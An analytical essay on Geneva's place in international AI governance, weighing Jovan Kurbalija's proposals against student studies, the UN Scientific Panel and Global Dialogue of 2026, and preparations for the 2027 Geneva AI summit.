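Unlike a painted ceiling, a donated model gives advice, which reflects its makers' choices about data and acceptable answers. In early 2025, users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot found that it repeated Beijing's official position on Taiwan. If the UN depended on a model from one government, it would rely on one country's choices, which Kurbalija wanted to avoid. Open training data would let outsiders look for such problems, and the UN could compare answers from several donated models. Both safeguards require expert staff, which makes the system more expensive. Wealthy states would also be best placed to donate, as the early interest from the Gulf suggests.

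### The Swiss AI Trinity

Kurbalija also proposed a plan for all of Switzerland, which he called the Swiss AI Trinity. It combines entrepreneurship in Zurich, governance in Geneva, and subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be taken as close as possible to the people they affect. As Digital Watch's *Switzerland's unique AI path* describes it, Zurich would turn research from ETH Zurich, its technical university, into products. Geneva would work on international rules and standards, and bring AI tools into negotiations and global institutions. Cantons and communes would develop AI that suits local needs, supported by small grants, libraries that teach people to use it, and lessons from primary school onwards.

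He presented the plan as an alternative to copying the United States or China. In a later post, summarised in Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026*, he accepted that Switzerland may not win a race for computing power. By February 2026 he was calling subsidiarity the most crucial part of the Trinity, in a text published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) also listed subsidiarity as a national strength, alongside direct democracy and legal reliability.

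A global hub can be compatible with a preference for local decisions, because subsidiarity also allows a higher level to act when a lower one cannot do the job. A commune can decide whether its school uses a chatbot, but it cannot test a frontier model built in California or agree with other countries on how to mark AI-generated video. Subsidiarity supports international action on such problems, although it gives no particular reason to hold the meetings in Geneva.

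The two ideas conflict when international rules limit local choices. Trade law gives international standards some force, so a standard that experts agree on in Geneva could make it harder for a government to write stricter rules. Kurbalija's plan also relies on Swiss conditions. Swiss cantons and communes raise taxes and have legal powers, while a town council in a poorer country may lack both the money and the authority to choose its own AI. Geneva would best serve subsidiarity by offering such places expertise and usable tools that they are free to refuse.

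### Two student studies of Geneva's position

In 2025, two groups of master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute examined the city's role. In *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, Goel, Nilkanth and Singh (2025) concluded that Geneva keeps its moral legitimacy but that its "strategic centrality is declining". Singh's harsh verdict on multilateral institutions comes from this study. The students mapped those institutions and interviewed only three people: a trade law researcher, an official at a UN agency and a consultant on digital governance. One interviewee called Geneva a workshop for ideas and said that decisions increasingly happen in places such as New York and Riyadh. Another thought that wealthy states dominated its AI meetings. All three still considered Geneva better than New York at connecting the Global North and South.

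Three interviews cannot show that Geneva's influence has declined, which would require measuring it at different times. The students acknowledge the small sample as their main limitation. Their conclusion is plausible because it fits the history of the Global Digital Compact, which governments negotiated in New York, but the interviews add little independent evidence.

*Multistakeholder Approaches to AI Governance in Geneva* (Abifadel, Djima and Hamilton, 2025) drew on broader evidence: a focus group of five and interviews with 20 people, of whom seven were from governments, five from civil society, four from international organisations, three from academia and one from the private sector. The interviewees valued Geneva's neutrality, its range of expertise and the trust that comes from working in a fairly small town where people meet easily. A European diplomat and several others thought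 Geneva should develop and test standards and other non-binding norms, and leave high-level political bargaining to New York.

Microsoft was a partner in the project and helped to choose the participants. The students recommended more private-sector involvement and a shift of focus from AI's risks to its opportunities, both of which favor technology companies. But they also proposed inspections of AI systems, which are less favorable to such companies, so the partnership does not discredit the work. The choice of participants is a greater concern, because most held prominent roles in Geneva and were likely to think well of the city.

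The students' criticisms are more convincing for the same reason. They described organisations that work in parallel and often don't know about each other's AI projects or events. This fits Diplo's count, which showed that Geneva's websites seldom link to one another. The students also found that few leading AI developers have a presence in the city, and one academic told them that Microsoft was the only big technology company there. They wanted to interview more people from the private sector but found only one who was available, which supports this finding.

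One civil-society expert argued, much as Kurbalija did, that existing rules on data, intellectual property, safety and liability would solve some of AI's immediate problems if governments applied them carefully. The interviews were anonymous, so readers can't tell how independent the expert was of Kurbalija's circle.

An NGO representative said the budget crisis makes cooperation harder because organisations competing for the same shrinking grants keep their ideas from rivals who might use them to win the money. If that is common, training more staff to use AI will not bring Geneva's institutions together, and Kurbalija's proposed fund could become another grant to compete for. The fund would do more good if it reserved part of its money for joint projects between organisations.

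## His plan for the 2027 summit, and what happened in 2026

The week after the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, Kurbalija published ten suggestions for the next one, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. He begins his text for Diplo, *AI Summit in Geneva*, by saying that each host has given the series its own character. He associates Bletchley Park in 2023 with concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), Seoul in 2024 with innovation and security, Paris in 2025 with the economy and society, and New Delhi with development and inclusion.

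The summits' own documents mostly support this reading, but not in every detail. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also covered bias, privacy and human rights, and did not mention extinction. The leaders' declaration in Seoul put inclusion alongside safety and innovation well before New Delhi. Kurbalija leaves out Seoul's most concrete result, a promise by 16 AI companies to publish plans for handling severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within set limits. The Paris statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The hosts' themes in New Delhi were people, planet and progress. Schneider (2026) said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that Switzerland supported this focus.

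### What he proposed

Kurbalija again argues for governing AI with existing rules, and adds that governments often lack the political will to apply them. He expects AI governance to be more about applying and amending those rules than writing new ones, and thinks this will "naturally" happen in Geneva. But locating the work in Geneva doesn't give governments that will. The WTO is based there, and the United States still blocked its appeals body.

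On trust, he wants Switzerland to promote a "trust but verify" approach, based on a realistic discussion of risks. He argues that institutions shouldn't be judged only by their efficiency, because they also represent countries and preserve knowledge. His example is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, which dismissed officials so fast that much of their knowledge was lost. On multilateralism, he asks why governments would create new structures when they could reform the UN, partly with AI. For instance, software could trace how each contribution to a public consultation affected the final document.

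His other points are innovation, subsidiarity, apprenticeships, sovereignty over data and AI, and a concrete meaning for the phrase "AI must serve humanity". He also includes "EspriTech", his name for studying technology through older ideas, including those of Rousseau, Mary Shelley and others who spent time in Geneva.

### Existing rules and frontier models

Others in Switzerland had made a similar case for using existing rules. In July 2025, *Break the silos, Bridge the gap*, a paper from the Swiss think tank foraus, proposed that specialists from Geneva's UN agencies help governments decide how best to apply the regulations they already have. This makes sense for hiring, copyright or medical software, where an agency knows the field and AI is a new way of doing something familiar.

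It makes much less sense for the training and release of frontier models, over which no organisation in Geneva has a mandate. The ITU's AI work consists of knowledge, skills, standards and policy, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*. The ITU cannot inspect a model or delay its release. Its members could in theory give it these powers, but even modest extensions of its role meet resistance. Before the ITU's main conference in Doha in November 2026, the Internet Society argued against expanding the ITU's mandate into areas of internet governance that multistakeholder organisations manage, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026).

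The powers that do exist are in Washington and Brussels. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. The American approach is mostly voluntary. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

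Later that month the US government went further and used export controls against Fable, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who guessed that officials chose export controls because they had no more direct way to shut the model down. The episode supports half of Kurbalija's claim, because the government relied on a kind of law that long predates frontier AI. But the law was American, and Geneva had no part in the decision.

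Diplo's own newsletter, Digital Watch, took up the problem that June. *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) asked who should be able to use such systems, on what conditions, and who has the authority to switch them off. Kurbalija repeats his telephone test in his February text, but a government worried about a model due for release next week would have nobody in Geneva to call.

He could reply that he wrote "more about" existing rules, not "only", and that he allowed for amendments. He is probably right that most of the everyday problems AI causes fall under some existing law. But if a few problems could do far more damage than the rest, the number of problems is a poor guide to priorities. There is also no treaty on testing frontier models to amend, so somebody would have to write one or turn the companies' promises from Seoul into law.

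### The Scientific Panel and the climate panel

Kurbalija also suggests that the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI learn from the "Geneva-based IPCC", the body that assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC's secretariat is in Geneva, in the same building as Diplo. He misnames it the "International Panel on Climate Change". The first word should be "Intergovernmental", and the role of governments explains much of the panel's influence.

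Governments nominate many of the scientists who write an IPCC report. The authors assess published research, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that each change fits the evidence. A government that has accepted every sentence finds it awkward to dismiss the summary later. Delegates have approved summaries in Stockholm, in Incheon, South Korea, and, during the pandemic, online. Geneva hosts the IPCC's small secretariat and offers easy contact with diplomats, but the procedure seems to work almost anywhere.

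The AI panel has copied only part of the IPCC's model. The panel's 40 members published their first report, of about 50 pages, on 1 July 2026. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The IPCC has a similar rule. But governments did not approve the AI report line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries, so they can ignore its findings more easily.

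Copying the whole procedure would create a worse problem, because a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. According to the AI panel, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least ten times in six years. The panel worries that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. As a compromise, governments could approve a page or two of key findings each year, which would sacrifice detail but gain speed and some political weight.

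### Has the fear of catastrophe passed?

Kurbalija says attention has moved from existential risks, the focus in 2023, to "existing risks", such as disinformation and lost jobs, and increasingly to "exclusion risks", such as a few companies monopolising AI. That was a fair description of the summits up to February 2026, but it became less accurate over the summer.

On the eve of the UN's July meeting in Geneva, UN News asked, in a story republished by allAfrica (2026), whether AI could benefit humanity without causing "catastrophic harm". The Scientific Panel reported that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lagged behind the agents' abilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that societies were undergoing an experiment without a plan or their consent, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. Catastrophic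 harm is broader than extinction, and much of the meeting dealt with children, human rights and access to technology, but the larger fears clearly persisted.

DENIC reports that 1,384 employees of leading AI companies warned in a joint statement on 20 July that AI's capabilities could soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. By late September, researchers and executives were openly disagreeing about whether to slow down, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

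The shift Kurbalija noticed may be mainly among governments. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the July meeting, only governments ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Kurbalija spends much of his time with diplomats, so he may have mistaken their priorities for everyone's.

He also attributes low trust in AI, especially in the United States, partly to the "doomer" warnings of 2023 and 2024, and cites a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos that found more excitement in Asia and more nervousness in developed countries. Ipsos had already found a similar gap in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when 78 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 35 per cent of Americans thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The warnings may have made Americans more nervous, but they can't have created the gap.

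### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN in New York chaired it. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil-society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, more than 20 of the UN's 193 members seem not to have attended.

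The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. But DENIC reports that the US government rejects the Dialogue.

The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explained beforehand. Its main product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging on four points, probably because hardly anyone would object to them. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity; large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

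That summary followed more than 1,500 written submissions and would have been a good test of Kurbalija's idea of using AI to show contributors what happened to their comments.

The legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! doubted that the participants agreed on much. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention human rights in theirs. The scholars also found very little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security. They were more hopeful about access to AI technology, on which they thought the UN could obtain real commitments.

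In a joint account in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions called the meeting an important start but said they had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and for stronger links with the AI summit series. Komaitis had described better access as an advantage of Geneva over New York, but a process designed by the General Assembly evidently doesn't gain all of that advantage by meeting in Geneva.

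The UN resolution that set up the Dialogue scheduled its first session alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The two remained separate, with the Dialogue answering to the General Assembly and AI for Good keeping its own programme, which included practical matters such as testing AI models and detecting deepfakes. The ITU also used the week to hold the first meeting of a new commission of about 44 members, which includes presidents as well as executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. DENIC notes that the commission has no civil-society representatives and that nobody has explained how it relates to the Scientific Panel. Concentrating events in Geneva made it easy to attend several in one trip, but it also produced another body with an overlapping subject.

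Kurbalija does not appear to have published his own verdict on the Dialogue. Before it opened, Digital Watch's *Why Geneva’s AI week matters more than a single summit* emphasised that it would overlap with AI for Good and the annual WSIS Forum, three processes that people usually treat separately. The next Dialogue will lose most of the benefit of that overlap because it takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third Dialogue.

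### Geneva, New York and the travelling summits

| | Geneva's standing organisations | The UN process in New York | The AI summit series |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Most states, though it varies by organisation | All 193 UN members | Whoever the host invites |
| **Powers** | Treaties, standards and advice, each in its own field | Can create UN bodies and set their tasks, but cannot bind states on AI by resolution | Voluntary declarations and company promises |
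| **Continuity** | Permanent staff, with shrinking budgets | The Assembly is permanent; the Dialogue has one more session and the panel a three-year term | A new host and agenda each time |
| **Companies and civil society** | From votes in the ILO to almost no role in WTO negotiations | They can comment and sometimes speak, but governments decide | Good access for large companies; civil society depends on the host |

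The summits have obtained the most specific promises from companies that build frontier models, but a new host can move on to other subjects, as Paris did after Seoul. Geneva's organisations are better at following up. One suitable task is to help carry out Costa Rica's proposal at the Dialogue that groups of countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting AI incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the proposal. ISO, the IEC and the ITU know how to do this kind of work, although international standards often take years.

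New York can give such work a political mandate. In October 2025 the Geneva Graduate Institute (2025) recommended that coordinating bodies in Geneva gather findings and pass them to the political processes in New York. That seems a more realistic ambition for Geneva than replacing New York, though somebody would have to pay for it during the budget crisis.

The United States and China also have a channel outside all three routes. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the Scientific Panel, the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between them on frontier models could therefore achieve more than a declaration by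 a hundred other governments, but those governments, and civil society everywhere, would have no part in negotiating it. Geneva can still host such talks, as it did in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI there.

China is also building an organisation of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, and by the end of August it had 38 members, according to DENIC. Brazil and South Africa, which both signed, were on Kurbalija's list of countries whose NGOs and researchers Geneva should attract. The treaty gives such groups no role, so Geneva could still offer them one. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

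### Preparing for June 2027

The Swiss government set the summit's theme and priorities in August 2026. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to make its use trustworthy and safe, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Innovation and trust are both among Kurbalija's ten headings, but the words are so common in AI policy that the overlap is weak evidence of his influence. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. Her tasks include attracting senior participants and encouraging initiatives that the summit could launch.

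ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the federal budget for organising the summit at nearly 6 million francs. The 2003 WSIS summit cost Switzerland more than three times as much, though the two sums may not cover the same things. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, was confident of success despite the rather small budget.

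Events called "Road to Geneva" are meant to gather ideas from governments, companies, researchers and civil society before the summit. Respondents to an earlier consultation, which ICT4Peace reported on in April, wanted to know how the organisers would set the agenda, choose participants and use the comments they received. The report recommended practical cooperation on trustworthy AI instead of a universal treaty, much as Kurbalija had in February.

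Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, was less patient. Andrey (2026) wrote in *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November that the summit must bring results and not just a nice group photo, because AI systems were becoming more powerful within weeks and months.
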